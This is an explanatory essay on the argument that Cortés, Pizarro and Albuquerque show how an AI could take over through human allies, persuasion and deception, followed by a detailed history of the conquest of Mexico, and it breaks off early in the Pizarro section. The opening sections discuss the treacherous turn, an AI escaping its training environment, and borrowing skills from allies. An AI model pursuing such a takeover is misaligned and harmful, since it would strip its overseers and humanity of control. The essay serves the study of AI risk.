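# Cortés, Pizarro and other small-group conquests as precedents for AI takeover through persuasion and alliance

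## What is the argument from the conquistadors, and what does it oppose?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain control of human affairs and the people who previously held that control can no longer win it back. Writers on AI risk disagree about how likely this is, including about how powerful an AI would need to be to succeed. Since 2020, some of them have looked for an answer in the history of small-group conquests, in which a few hundred or a few thousand outsiders defeated or captured a far larger state. This happened several times between 1500 and 1800, including under Hernán Cortés in Mexico and Francisco Pizarro in Peru. Their forces were tiny at the outset and grew by gaining local allies, which were states, factions or individuals inside the region who joined the newcomers for their own reasons.

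Daniel Kokotajlo drew the comparison between these conquests and AI takeover in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), published by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The paper also covers a third commander, the Portuguese Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. From the three cases, Kokotajlo concluded that a small AI might take over the world in "mildly favorable circumstances", and that it would not need overwhelming power.

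### Basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. As Bostrom defines it, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*). The definition does not specify which advantages the actor needs.

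Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for one way of reaching and using such a lead. An AI whose aims conflict with those of its makers cooperates while it is weak, because they could still correct it or switch it off, and turns on them once it is strong enough to win. Anything that lowers the strength it needs to win, such as help from human allies, therefore makes the turn come sooner.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), distinguishes several ways AI systems could hold a decisive strategic advantage. A single AI agent might be able to take over without help from other AI agents, or a set of agents might be able to do so by coordinating. Many agents might also seek power separately, over a short or long period, and collectively leave humans with none. None of these definitions mentions help from humans. But Carlsmith also remarks that no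 human today could take over the world without the cooperation of other humans, and the conquistador cases concern this kind of cooperation.

Takeover competence is the set of practical skills needed to win and keep control, such as planning, supply, command, judging allies and governing, as distinct from skill at deceiving. A reader's comment on *The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against AI doom, lists eight abilities of this sort for the AI case, including strategic planning, cybersecurity, controlling physical systems, engineering and running large organisations. Getting humans to do what one wants is only one of the eight.

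### The view that a conqueror must outweigh everyone else

Kokotajlo has said that the post answered claims he had heard from several people, including Katja Grace of AI Impacts and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. As he summarised them, one entity can take over the world only if it has more power than the rest of the world combined. It must either start out very powerful, as the United States or China does, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. Such growth would require an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and the explosion would have to stay in one place. The people he was answering thought it more likely to spread widely. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk of June 2020, Kokotajlo said that on this view, an AI that starts out in a laboratory, with little money and few resources, could gain that much power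 only through god-like intelligence or technology.

Christiano had set out much of the reasoning years earlier, in a guest note for *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Christiano argued that big groups overtake small ones. New technologies usually spread across the whole world, or in wartime across a country or coalition. A small group with a technical lead still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its lead is large enough to make up for its small size. The group also has a motive to sell or lease its technology, which is worth more the more widely people use it.

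Suppose a project commands a share *s* of the world's resources, and its AI makes each unit *m* times as productive as anyone else's. The project outproduces the rest of the world only if *m* × *s* is greater than 1 − *s*. With one hundred-thousandth of the world's resources, it needs a multiplier of about 100,000. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity. In the discussion below the note, he added that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold jump would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a jump of the required size was conceivable but unlikely.

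One reader objected that a project need not win half the world economy. Control of a well-chosen part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough, and a project that steals fast enough need not produce the wealth itself. Christiano replied that theft works only for someone who is better at it than the rest of the world. He thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that a firm that became dominant through production would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start seizing those of others. By 2014, then, the dispute had already turned to whether a group could gain power by taking wealth rather than producing it. The conquistadors are relevant because they were not more productive than the empires they attacked and had far fewer resources when they landed.

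### The argument step by step

Set out as premises, Kokotajlo's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. In the early sixteenth century three small European forces won control of two empires and of a great ocean trade, against opponents with vastly more people and wealth.
2. Their technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so.
3. They also had more strategic and diplomatic skill, or more experience, and again the margin was moderate.
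4. They made up the difference in strength largely through local allies, and they fought their rivals in succession instead of all at once.
5. A force can therefore take over a much larger society without first being stronger than the whole of it.
6. An AI could have advantages over people of about the same size as the conquistadors' advantages, and could find human allies as they did.
7. So an AI takeover does not require god-like technology or an ability to persuade anyone of anything.

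The first four premises support the fifth by counterexample, so one sound case would be enough. The sixth premise is an analogy between two very different kinds of newcomer, and sixteenth-century history alone cannot establish it. Kokotajlo begins his post by stating that he is not a historian, and he grants that the cases prove nothing about AI, even if they are suggestive.

Kokotajlo tried to check that he had not just picked three lucky men. When he knew only of Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that he would find other cases from the same period, and a brief search turned up Albuquerque, whom he had never heard of. He thought three such careers from one small region within a few decades were too many to explain by chance or exceptional personal talent. He also doubted that technology alone explained them. He did not think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given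 them his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and left, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He thought they would have lacked practice. The Spanish and Portuguese had met and subdued many strange societies, while the defenders had never met such invaders, a difference that can be called the experience gap.

Instead of weighing one side against the other, Kokotajlo described takeover in the talk as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey, in which each victory brings allies for the next fight. In the written discussion that followed, one participant compared this with great fortunes. The richest people, the participant argued, are better than the average person by enough to stay at the head of an enterprise that can grow to the size of the world economy, but they are not a million times cleverer or more hard-working. If conquest works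 the same way, then beyond some threshold its extent depends more on how much there is to conquer than on the size of the conqueror's advantage, and the inequality above measures the wrong thing.

### Four lessons

Kokotajlo drew four lessons from the conquests, each about a handicap that the conquerors overcame. The handicap most important to his argument was their tiny share of the world's resources. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan, the leading city of the Aztec empire, had, and neither Spain nor Portugal put anything like its full strength into these wars. Kokotajlo conceded that Cortés and Pizarro may have gained a respectful hearing because they claimed to speak for a great king. By analogy, he pictured AI takeover as a war between human factions, one of which has AI advisers who end up in charge.

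The conquistadors had only a modest edge in technology and cunning. Kokotajlo suggested that for AI, superior software might be enough, such as software that is better at piloting drones, missile defence, cyberattack, analysing military intelligence and propaganda. In a world already full of AI systems that people mostly control, one system might need to be only somewhat better than the others. He added that his conclusion would be even stronger if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning, since they would have won with even less. That follows only if nothing else, such as epidemic disease, made up for the missing advantage.

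The conquistadors also knew very little when they began. Cortés set out on rumours of a rich empire, in a region Spaniards had known for less than thirty years, and learned its politics as he went. Kokotajlo compares him to an AI that works out that it is in a training environment and escapes, knowing only a few general facts about its makers. If it learns quickly, its early ignorance may not prevent a takeover.

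The last handicap, disunity, astonished Kokotajlo most. Cortés was acting against orders and had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him. Pizarro's conquest of Peru turned into a civil war among the conquerors, and Albuquerque took the port of Malacca in defiance of a Portuguese rival. Yet no local ruler managed to play the Europeans off against each other and win. Kokotajlo attributed this partly to cunning and "mostly other things", which he did not name, except to say that the invaders were presumably united where it mattered. This is the least developed part of the post. If the lesson holds, quarrels among AI systems would protect people less than they might hope. Carlsmith's category of agents who disempower humanity without coordinating allows for the same possibility.

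### From a forum comment to a later review

The idea predates Kokotajlo's post of 29 February 2020. In October 2014 JoshuaFox, a member of Grace's reading group, offered the Spanish in America as an example of a decisive strategic advantage. He argued that a few hundred men with superior technology had conquered a large empire, and that this was no fluke because it had happened at least twice. Others replied that the Spaniards had owed their success to hostage-taking and disease, and that far more than a few hundred had fought, because many discontented locals joined them. Some years later Kokotajlo answered in the same thread that an AI would have local allies too. He afterwards acknowledged that his 2020 post probably took its basic idea from JoshuaFox's comment, which he had forgotten when he wrote the post.

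JoshuaFox used the conquests to show what superior technology can do, while Kokotajlo later used them to show how little superiority is necessary. Both readings fit Bostrom's definition, because it includes "other advantages" and requires only that they be sufficient.

Critics of the post pressed the point about disease, and Kokotajlo added the caveat that the lessons held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least." After reading three long histories, he withdrew the caveat and said his original claims were correct. By the June talk he had read some of this history and said his overall opinion had not changed. In a later review of the post, he wrote that he had known only encyclopaedia articles when he wrote it, and that it had held up well against the books. He said he thought the post mattered because many people he respected had seemed to believe that a hostile AI would need god-like powers,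 and history contained plenty of counterexamples. He has also called Cortés and Pizarro precedents for the treacherous turn, though he hesitated to say the same of Albuquerque.

### Why the order of abilities matters

The argument also affects a more hopeful view of the order in which AI's abilities will arrive. Human writing is full of lies, flattery and bargaining, so a system that learns from it may become good at deceiving early. The skills needed to take over may come late, since much of that competence depends on practice in situations where mistakes have serious consequences and feedback is slow. *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world* (2023) gives a version of this view, in which some AI will wrongly believe it can take over the world before any AI can. It imagines an early AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as something like a child with an IQ of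 200 and unusual access to resources. This AGI would surpass the US government or Google where experience gives decent feedback, as in manipulating public opinion, but it would be weaker at fighting wars, which requires causal models that are hard to test.

Weak systems would then fail first, and visibly. An AI with bad values would give itself away while people could still stop it. This alternative to the treacherous turn is called a "sordid stumble", a phrase associated with Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who critiqued Bostrom in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015). Less than a month after the conquistador post, Kokotajlo (2020) asked in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* which events of this sort might change the minds of governments and AI researchers. Carlsmith notes that people who catch an AI in a failed attempt can learn from it.

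There are reasons not to rely on this too heavily. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI which rationally attempts a takeover must see at least some realistic chance of success. A weak system that judges its abilities correctly may therefore wait, and a visible failure requires a misjudgement or a gamble. *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* treats a premature attempt as possible but does not call it very likely. Competence could also come early. The comment on *The bullseye framework* points out that controlling people takes many of the same skills as running a multinational corporation, and companies will want AI that can run one.

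The conquests suggest that an AI could also get around the gap by borrowing the skills it lacks. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards took part in the final assault on Tenochtitlan beside 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors, which made them at most a little over one per cent of the attackers. An AI with human allies might use their generals, engineers and officials, and could make a serious attempt long before it had such abilities itself. The period in which weak systems fail visibly would then be shorter, or might not come at all. But somebody still had to choose the Spaniards' allies, hold them together and govern afterwards, which also takes practical skill. How much takeover competence did Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque have to bring with them, how much did their allies supply, and could an AI whose main talent was persuasion manage with less?

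## How did Cortés and his allies bring down the Aztec empire?

Cortés brought about 500 soldiers to Mexico in 1519. When Tenochtitlan fell two years later, about 900 Spaniards were besieging it alongside tens of thousands of Indigenous warriors, whose rulers had their own reasons for wanting the city defeated.

Much of what historians know about these two years comes from Cortés himself. The *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, finished on 30 October 1520, describes to the Spanish king what Cortés had done since the previous summer. The historian Camilla Townsend notes in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that his letters are the only surviving documents that an eyewitness certainly wrote during the war. They are also a legal defence. Cortés had sailed from Cuba without the governor's permission, and Charles could annex land only if its people submitted freely or lost a just war.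 Cortés therefore had a strong motive to claim that the Aztec emperor had submitted and that his people had then rebelled. Other Spanish soldiers wrote later, two of them in the 1560s, and the earliest surviving Indigenous accounts date from the 1540s.

### An empire of taxed cities

The Mexica, the people of Tenochtitlan, dominated central Mexico in alliance with two neighbouring cities, Texcoco and Tlacopan. Other cities could join the empire peacefully and pay an annual tax, or fight a war they would probably lose. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press) that the Mexica wanted dominance and taxes and did not try to control their subjects' politics, religion or economies directly. They practised indirect rule, governing through existing local rulers, taxes and offices instead of replacing them.

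Indirect rule takes few resources, but it leaves each subject city with its own leaders and warriors, so the city can change sides. The Totonacs, who lived near the Gulf coast, told Cortés that the Mexica had recently conquered them and complained that the emperor, Moctezuma, took their sons for sacrifice.

The Mexica also had neighbours they had never conquered. The most important was Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four city-states on the way from the coast to Tenochtitlan. Mexica territory surrounded it, and its people went without salt and cotton because they could not trade for them. Cortés estimated its population at 500,000.

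### The coast: Malintzin and the tax collectors

The expedition reached the coast near present-day Veracruz in April 1519. Douglas Daniel's *Tactical Factors in the Spanish Conquest of the Aztecs* gives its strength as 508 soldiers, 100 sailors and 16 horses. The historian Matthew Restall has written that 450 men left Cuba with Cortés, while Bernard Grunberg's 2022 review of Restall's *Cuando Moctezuma conoció a Cortés* puts the number at almost 600.

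On the way, after a battle in Tabasco, Maya rulers had given Cortés a young enslaved woman named Malintzin. She spoke Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica and the Tlaxcalans. Gerónimo de Aguilar, whom Cortés had found in Yucatán, spoke Maya and Spanish. At first, Malintzin translated Nahuatl into Maya, and Aguilar translated the Maya into Spanish for Cortés. The University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* credits Malintzin with diplomatic and linguistic skill in turning enemies into allies. She had not chosen the work. Jason Dyck's 2024 review of recent books on the conquests, *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reports that Restall regrets having called women in her position "involuntary" mistresses and now thinks "teenage sex slave" more accurate.

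Cortés won his first allies among the Totonacs partly by deceiving them. *The Discovery and Conquest of Mexico*, Bernal Díaz del Castillo's memoir of serving under Cortés, describes how he did it. When five Mexica tax collectors arrived while the Spaniards were in Totonac country, Cortés urged the Totonac leaders to arrest them. That night he secretly freed two of the five, pretended to know nothing about the arrest, and sent them to Moctezuma with a message of friendship. The Totonacs had now defied the emperor, so they needed Spanish protection more than before, and they saw Cortés as their protector. Moctezuma had reason to think of him as a friend who had rescued his officials.

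Cortés deceived his own men too. Some of them wanted to go back to Cuba, and four had planned to steal a ship. He had the ships run aground on the pretext that they were not seaworthy. On 16 August 1519 he set out for the interior with 300 foot soldiers and 15 horsemen, leaving 150 men in a new fort at Veracruz. He took several Totonac leaders with him so that their people would not harm the garrison.

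### Tlaxcala: battle, then alliance

The Totonacs advised Cortés to seek an alliance with Tlaxcala. Moctezuma's subjects on the frontier offered him a safe road around Tlaxcala, but he trusted the Totonacs more. Daniel dates his crossing into Tlaxcala to 20 August, while Carballo dates it to early September. The later date fits better with the stops Cortés described, which add up to at least two weeks on the road.

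The Tlaxcalans and their Otomi allies attacked. Cortés claimed that more than 149,000 men joined a single assault on his camp, which would have been almost a third of the population he gave for the whole province. Even if the real number was far smaller, the Spaniards were in serious trouble. Cortés overheard some of his men saying that he was mad and that they would go back to the sea without him if necessary.

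Cortés responded by terrorizing the Tlaxcalans. Before dawn, while their army was elsewhere, he led horsemen, infantry and Indigenous allies out to burn villages. When about fifty men brought food to his camp, he questioned several of them, decided the group were spies, and had their hands cut off. Townsend thinks the attacks on villages persuaded the Tlaxcalans to make peace. They had hated the Mexica for decades, but now they also faced a second powerful enemy, whose raids their army could not stop.

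The elder Xicotencatl and Maxixcatzin, who each ruled one of Tlaxcala's four city-states, favoured an alliance. The younger Xicotencatl, who commanded the warriors, opposed it. Cortés wrote that a delegation offered allegiance to the Spanish king, explaining that Tlaxcala had never had a master but preferred submission to the destruction of its homes and families. The talk of allegiance suited his legal case, so it is weak evidence of what the Tlaxcalans thought they were agreeing to. They sealed the alliance by offering their rulers' daughters in marriage.

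Envoys from Moctezuma had watched much of the fighting. They offered annual tribute if Cortés would stay away from Tenochtitlan, and warned him that the Tlaxcalans would betray him. The Tlaxcalans gave him the same warning about the Mexica. Cortés was delighted. "I dissembled with both parties", he told the king. He privately thanked each side for its advice and let it believe that he trusted it more than the other.

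Cortés allied with Tlaxcala, an independent state, in September 1519, about nine months before he fled Tenochtitlan in mid-1520. Kokotajlo's post wrongly places the alliance after the flight and describes Tlaxcala as a city thinking about rebelling against the Aztecs. This makes the Spaniards look more self-sufficient than they were. Cortés had thousands of Tlaxcalan warriors with him when he first entered Tenochtitlan, and he could retreat to Tlaxcala when he lost the city.

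### Cholula and the road to the capital

In October Cortés moved on to Cholula, a large city friendly to Moctezuma. The Tlaxcalans told him it was a trap. He went anyway, and they followed with an army, from which he kept five or six thousand men. For three days the Cholulans fed the Spaniards poorly and treated them coldly. Then a woman of the city warned Malintzin that an attack was coming and offered to shelter her. Cortés privately questioned a local man, who confirmed the warning. He then invited the nobles to a meeting, locked them in a room and signalled his troops to attack a crowd that had gathered by his quarters. By his own count they killed more than 3,000 people in two hours.

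Whether there was a plot is still uncertain. Townsend accepts that Cholula turned against the Spaniards, and thinks Moctezuma tried at least twice to have them killed on the road. Daniel writes only that the Spaniards supposed an ambush was coming. Much of the evidence reached Cortés from Cholula's enemies. Moctezuma had recently used gifts to win Cholula away from its alliance with the Tlaxcalans, and the massacre served their interests as well as Cortés's. Afterwards Cortés reconciled Cholula with Tlaxcala, which took Cholula away from Moctezuma.

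Cortés then told Moctezuma's envoys that the Cholulans blamed the emperor. He said he could hardly believe it of so great a ruler, but would now have to come as an enemy. This let Moctezuma deny everything, which he did, and made it harder for him to refuse a visit. The Spaniards entered Tenochtitlan on 8 November 1519. By Cortés's count, more than 4,000 warriors from Tlaxcala, Cholula and other cities had accompanied them on the way.

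Townsend argues that Moctezuma let the Spaniards into his capital because he could not risk a battle. He knew that they won in open country. Even if his army overwhelmed them with numbers, huge losses close to the capital would show his subjects that the Mexica were vulnerable, and failing to win quickly might set off revolts. He had already tried to buy the Spaniards off. On this account, he chose reasonably among bad options, and he may have hoped to learn about the Spaniards until they left.

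Historians also dispute the size of the city he ruled. Townsend puts its population at a quarter of a million. Restall prefers 60,000, but Grunberg says Restall offers no proof for that figure.

### Did Cortés rule through a captive emperor?

Historians have come to doubt the familiar story that Moctezuma surrendered his empire to Cortés on the day they met, and that Cortés took him prisoner a week later and governed through him. Both claims go back to Cortés himself.

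Cortés quoted a long speech in which Moctezuma recognised Charles as the descendant of an ancient lord and promised to obey him. Restall, who wrote a book about the day of the speech, told Publishers Weekly in *Questioning the Conquest* (2017) that many of the supposed facts he examined "turned out to not really be facts". Townsend thinks some of the speech may be genuine, because it resembles courtly Nahuatl and contains details that Cortés could not yet have known. But even genuine passages could have been courtesy to a guest rather than surrender, and the speech reached Cortés through two interpreters. Even Grunberg, who attacks Restall's book on almost every point, thinks Moctezuma very probably did not submit.

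Cortés's account of taking Moctezuma captive is harder to confirm or reject. He wrote that six days after arriving he posted guards at the street corners and went to the palace. He told Moctezuma that a local lord who had killed some Spaniards near the coast claimed to have acted on the emperor's orders. Cortés said he did not believe this, but talked Moctezuma into moving to the Spanish quarters until the truth was established. Later he had the lord burned alive and put Moctezuma in irons for part of that day. According to Cortés, Moctezuma then sent officials to collect gold for him, gave him a map of the coast and arranged the kidnapping of Cacamatzin, the ruler of Texcoco, who had refused to obey.

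Townsend, drawing on work by Francis Brooks, believes that Moctezuma's arrest took place in April 1520. She argues that a few hundred men who depended on the city for every meal could hardly have held its ruler for months without a revolt. Cortés supposedly controlled the empire from November to May, yet he sent no news of his triumph outside Mexico, even though he had men who could build a ship. One of his captains recalled that during these months no Spaniard went more than a musket shot from their quarters without permission. The *Annals of Tlatelolco*, the earliest known Indigenous account, also places the arrest late. Restall rejects the imprisonment altogether, but Grunberg says that many witnesses in archive documents contradict him. Townsend also cites sworn witnesses who described a round-the-clock guard, but she thinks they were describing only the last few weeks.

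Cortés's own letter suggests that his control was weak. He wrote that Moctezuma often went on outings with five or six Spaniards and at least 3,000 of his own followers. Moctezuma could have walked away with that escort, so he must have had some other reason to stay, perhaps fear of the damage a war would do. He may have lived under some kind of guard from November and still governed for himself. If Townsend's late date for his capture is right, Cortés held him hostage for around eighty days before the city rose against the Spaniards. Kokotajlo treats Cortés's rule through the captive emperor as established fact, and so credits Cortés with more success in the capital than the evidence supports.

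### Narváez, the massacre and the flight

In the spring of 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez, with a force much larger than Cortés's, to arrest him. Cortés left a garrison in Tenochtitlan under Pedro de Alvarado and marched to the coast. He exchanged letters with Narváez, demanded to see royal orders that he knew Narváez probably did not have, and accused him of treason. One night in late May, he attacked with 250 men. A sentry had warned Narváez, whose troops were armed and waiting, but Cortés's men fought their way up to his quarters, set the building on fire and captured him, losing two men. Cortés told the defeated soldiers that their leaders had misled them about the king's wishes, and hundreds joined him.

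According to Cortés, Moctezuma tried to exploit the quarrel between the Spaniards, which is relevant to Kokotajlo's puzzle about why no local ruler did so. Moctezuma exchanged messages and gifts with Narváez, who promised to free him, arrest Cortés and leave the country. Cortés also heard afterwards that the Mexica had expected the two forces to weaken each other and had planned to destroy the survivors. The plan was sound, but the quarrel ended after one night's fighting, before the Mexica could benefit from it.

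Meanwhile, Alvarado's men had massacred the celebrants at a religious festival in the capital, and the city had risen against the Spanish. In his letter, Cortés left out the massacre and blamed the revolt on Narváez. Cortés returned on 24 June and found the streets almost empty and the garrison short of food. The next day the Mexica attacked in such numbers that, he wrote, gunfire made no visible difference.

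Moctezuma died during the fighting. Cortés reported that the emperor went up to speak to the crowd and that a stone thrown by one of his own people fatally wounded him. Later Indigenous accounts, which Restall believes, blame the Spaniards. Grunberg objects that the Spaniards had no reason to kill the one man who might still have got them out. Kokotajlo presents the murder as certain, although historians disagree about it.

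Around 30 June the Spaniards and their allies tried to slip out of the city at night, using a portable wooden bridge to cross gaps in the causeway. Sentries raised the alarm. Cortés admitted to losing 150 Spaniards and more than 2,000 allies, but he had a strong motive to understate the losses because he was explaining a disaster to his king. Townsend puts the Spanish dead at 400 to 600. A Tlaxcalan guided the survivors around the lakes. They fought off a Mexica army near Otumba, helped by cavalry charges against its commanders, and by Cortés's account reached Tlaxcala on 5 July.

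### Rebuilding an alliance

The Tlaxcalans could have ended the war that week. The Spaniards were wounded and hungry, and Cortés feared that his hosts would kill them to recover their freedom. The people of the first town charged the Spaniards gold for food. But the lords of Tlaxcala came to promise their support, and spoke of the sons and brothers they had lost and of old wrongs the Mexica had done them. The Tlaxcalans had now fought openly against the Mexica and could expect them to take revenge.

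Many of the Spaniards begged to retreat to the coast. Cortés refused, arguing that any sign of fear would make their allies desert sooner. After twenty days he attacked Tepeaca, a nearby province allied with the Mexica. He treated people well in towns that submitted and enslaved people in those that resisted. He also founded a fortified town to guard the road to the sea. The Mexica competed for the same towns by offering a year's relief from taxes, but Townsend remarks that this was a distant benefit, while the Spanish horsemen were an immediate threat.

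Some new allies joined Cortés willingly. The ruler of Huaquechula sent word that a Mexica garrison was abusing his people and asked for help in driving it out. Cortés sent 200 foot soldiers, 13 horsemen and about 30,000 Indigenous warriors. On the way, the Spanish captain heard that the request was a trap. He arrested the envoys and the chiefs of Huejotzingo, an allied city, and sent them to Cortés in chains. Cortés questioned them through his interpreters, concluded that the captain had misunderstood, released them and went to Huaquechula himself. When he arrived, the townspeople had already surrounded the Mexica commanders. If Cortés had wrongly believed there was a trap, he could have lost both cities as allies.

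The Spanish force was also growing again, as new men joined those who had landed in 1519. Cortés's troops were cut off from resupply only for a time, though Kokotajlo describes them simply as cut off. Townsend counts seven ships arriving with men and supplies in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521. Grunberg estimates that about 2,100 conquistadors took part between 1517 and 1521.

The most valuable ally Cortés had yet to win was Texcoco, one of the empire's three ruling cities. Its royal family was divided, and Cortés had already interfered in the succession after the kidnapping of Cacamatzin. One faction now joined him. By February 1521, according to the University of Texas Libraries, warriors from Texcoco and Tlaxcala were helping the Spaniards occupy Texcoco and Tlacopan. This left Tenochtitlan without its two partners and gave the attackers a base on the lake.

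### Thirteen ships and a siege

Tenochtitlan stood on an island, and Cortés had learned during the flight how easily canoes could trap an army on the causeways. He therefore ordered thirteen brigantines, small warships with sails and oars. According to the American Historical Association's *Cortés Constructs Brigantines as Crucial Weapon*, he wanted ships that men could carry in pieces and assemble near the city. Tlaxcalans carried the parts overland. The plan needed European shipbuilders, but also a friendly country to build in and thousands of people willing to haul timber across the mountains.

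On 28 April 1521 Cortés reviewed his Spanish troops, who consisted of 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and about 700 other foot soldiers, with 18 guns. Nobody made a comparable count of the Indigenous army. Some later histories give figures as high as 240,000, above Kokotajlo's upper figure of 200,000. Grunberg cautions that sixteenth-century writers offered such figures as rough estimates. The Indigenous troops came mainly from Tlaxcala, Texcoco, Huejotzingo and Cholula, and more cities joined as the siege went on. The younger Xicotencatl, who had opposed the alliance, led 10,000 of the Tlaxcalans against his will.

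The siege began in May. Cortés divided his forces among the causeways and at first commanded the brigantines himself, because he thought his captains could manage on land. In his third letter to the king, excerpted by the American Historical Association as *Spaniards Assault Tenochtitlan* (2004), he reported only 200 Spanish infantry in his causeway camp and more than 250 men aboard the brigantines. The ships broke up the canoe fleets, protected the flanks of the troops on the causeways and kept food from reaching the island.

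As the blockade tightened, the city's remaining subject towns began to defect. Xochimilco, on the lake, and several Otomi villages offered their services and apologised for the delay. Cortés told them he would attack in two days and that they should come ready to fight. In *Cortés Decides to Destroy Tenochtitlan* (2004), another passage from the letter, he wrote that this was how he would learn "whether they were true allies".

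The alliance could shrink as fast as it grew. Many of the allies went home after the Mexica captured and sacrificed some forty Spaniards in one battle. The usual explanation for their return is that Mexica priests had promised victory within eight days and it did not come. Townsend notes that in Cortés's account, the surrounding peoples came back immediately after a messenger brought powder and crossbows from a newly arrived ship. She concludes that they were judging which side could replace its losses. The sequence fits her reading, though Cortés was not well placed to know the allies' motives.

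Cortés's army had been brought together by persuasion and deception, but it took Tenochtitlan through hunger and demolition. Smallpox had already killed many people on both sides, and the defenders were now starving. Cortés wrote that he saw no way to end the resistance except to destroy the city, which he called the most beautiful thing in the world. From a captured tower he judged that he held seven-eighths of it, and in the streets he found roots and bark that people had gnawed, according to his account in *Spaniards Construct Catapult Battering Ram* (2004). On 13 August 1521 the attackers captured Cuauhtémoc, the last Mexica emperor, and the fighting stopped.

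### Whose war was it?

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Restall called the people left out of the traditional story "invisible warriors". Some were enslaved or free Africans, but most were Indigenous, and they greatly outnumbered the Spaniards. Carballo likewise rejects the idea that 500 Spaniards toppled the empire, pointing to the guides, interpreters and tens of thousands of warriors who made victory possible. Stefan Rinke, whose work Dyck reviews, describes the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war. Restall now regrets the term "native allies", because local leaders often took the first step and could as well have called the Spaniards their allies.

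Historians disagree about how much credit Cortés deserves. According to HistoryNet's summary, Restall's later work portrays him as a mediocre captain who was lucky enough to survive a civil war among Indigenous peoples. Grunberg replies that Cortés quickly recognised the resentment within the empire and built a policy of alliances on it. He consulted his captains but made the final decisions, and he set himself above the alliance as the representative of a new legitimate power. Townsend agrees that the Spaniards would have starved or died without Indigenous help, but she thinks their technology and ships kept that help coming, and that some European force would have conquered the Mexica sooner or later.

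The record of the campaign suggests that Cortés was more than lucky. He exploited quarrels that already existed, and allies supplied most of his fighters, food, transport and local knowledge. But he repeatedly had to decide whom to believe, through interpreters and with little time, and he was right often enough to keep rivals fighting on the same side. He also made choices that nearly destroyed him, such as leaving Alvarado in charge of the capital. After that near-defeat, Tlaxcala's decision to take him back mattered more than anything he could do himself.

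The Tlaxcalans wanted to break the Mexica encirclement and remain self-governing. They fully achieved the first aim and partly achieved the second. For the rest of the sixteenth century they pressed their claim to be a semi-autonomous "Indian Republic" under Spain, and their warriors joined further conquests from Central America to what is now the south-western United States. The pictures they made to support their claims showed their ancestors welcoming Cortés with food and left out the battles of September 1519, while Otomi artists from the same region painted horsemen beheading people.

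Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards later betrayed their allies. Carballo adds that the allies did not foresee this because the empires they knew taxed their subjects and otherwise left them alone, and they expected the Spaniards to do much the same. Spain intended to rule far more directly. Tlaxcala had paid tribute to nobody in 1519, but after the war its leaders sent the Spanish crown a painted history, asking to be excused from paying tribute.

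## How did Pizarro seize the Inca emperor, and why did the empire take forty years to subdue?

In November 1532, eleven years after Tenochtitlan fell, Francisco Pizarro's force of 168 men captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in a single evening. The last independent Inca state survived until 1572.

### An empire at the end of a civil war

The Inca empire stretched along the Andes from present-day Ecuador to Chile. *Beyond Exotization and Likeness* (Lamana, 2005) puts its population at several million, and *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025) at perhaps ten million. Its rulers governed without money or writing. Officials kept accounts on knotted cords and filled state storehouses with cloth, food and gold. Relay runners could carry an order from Cajamarca, in the northern highlands, to the capital at Cuzco in five days, a journey that took a loaded porter forty. Inca rule was more direct than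 Mexica rule. The emperor could order goods, labourers and armies moved across the country, and anyone who controlled him might be able to do the same.

The Incas had begun their great expansion only about a century earlier, and many of the peoples they had conquered still had their own lords.

Huayna Capac, the last ruler of the undivided empire, died between about 1524 and 1528, around the time of a great epidemic, and two of his sons fought over the succession. According to anthropologist Alan Covey's *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* (2019), Huáscar was the acknowledged ruler in Cuzco, while Atahualpa was a military governor in the northern province of Quito with no legitimate claim to the throne. Atahualpa's envoys instead told the Spaniards that Atahualpa had been content with his share and Huáscar had attacked him. In 1532 Atahualpa's generals defeated Huáscar and captured him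 near Cuzco. Atahualpa was still in the north with a large army.

Atahualpa had won his war against Huáscar partly through terror, which left him with many enemies. The Cañari, a northern people, had sided with Huáscar, and Atahualpa punished them brutally. *Re-Visualizing History* (Mikecz, 2026) describes how a Cañari delegation then travelled to the coast to greet the Spaniards, who offered an unexpected chance to reverse the defeat. In one coastal valley, a chief told Pizarro that Atahualpa had killed 4,000 of his 5,000 people.

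### The road to Cajamarca

Pizarro had a 1529 royal contract to settle Peru with 250 Spaniards. It required him to approach native rulers peacefully and try to win their support. Covey lists the ways he broke its terms, such as sailing with too few men and failing to found the coastal town he had promised. Instead, he marched into the mountains to find Atahualpa.

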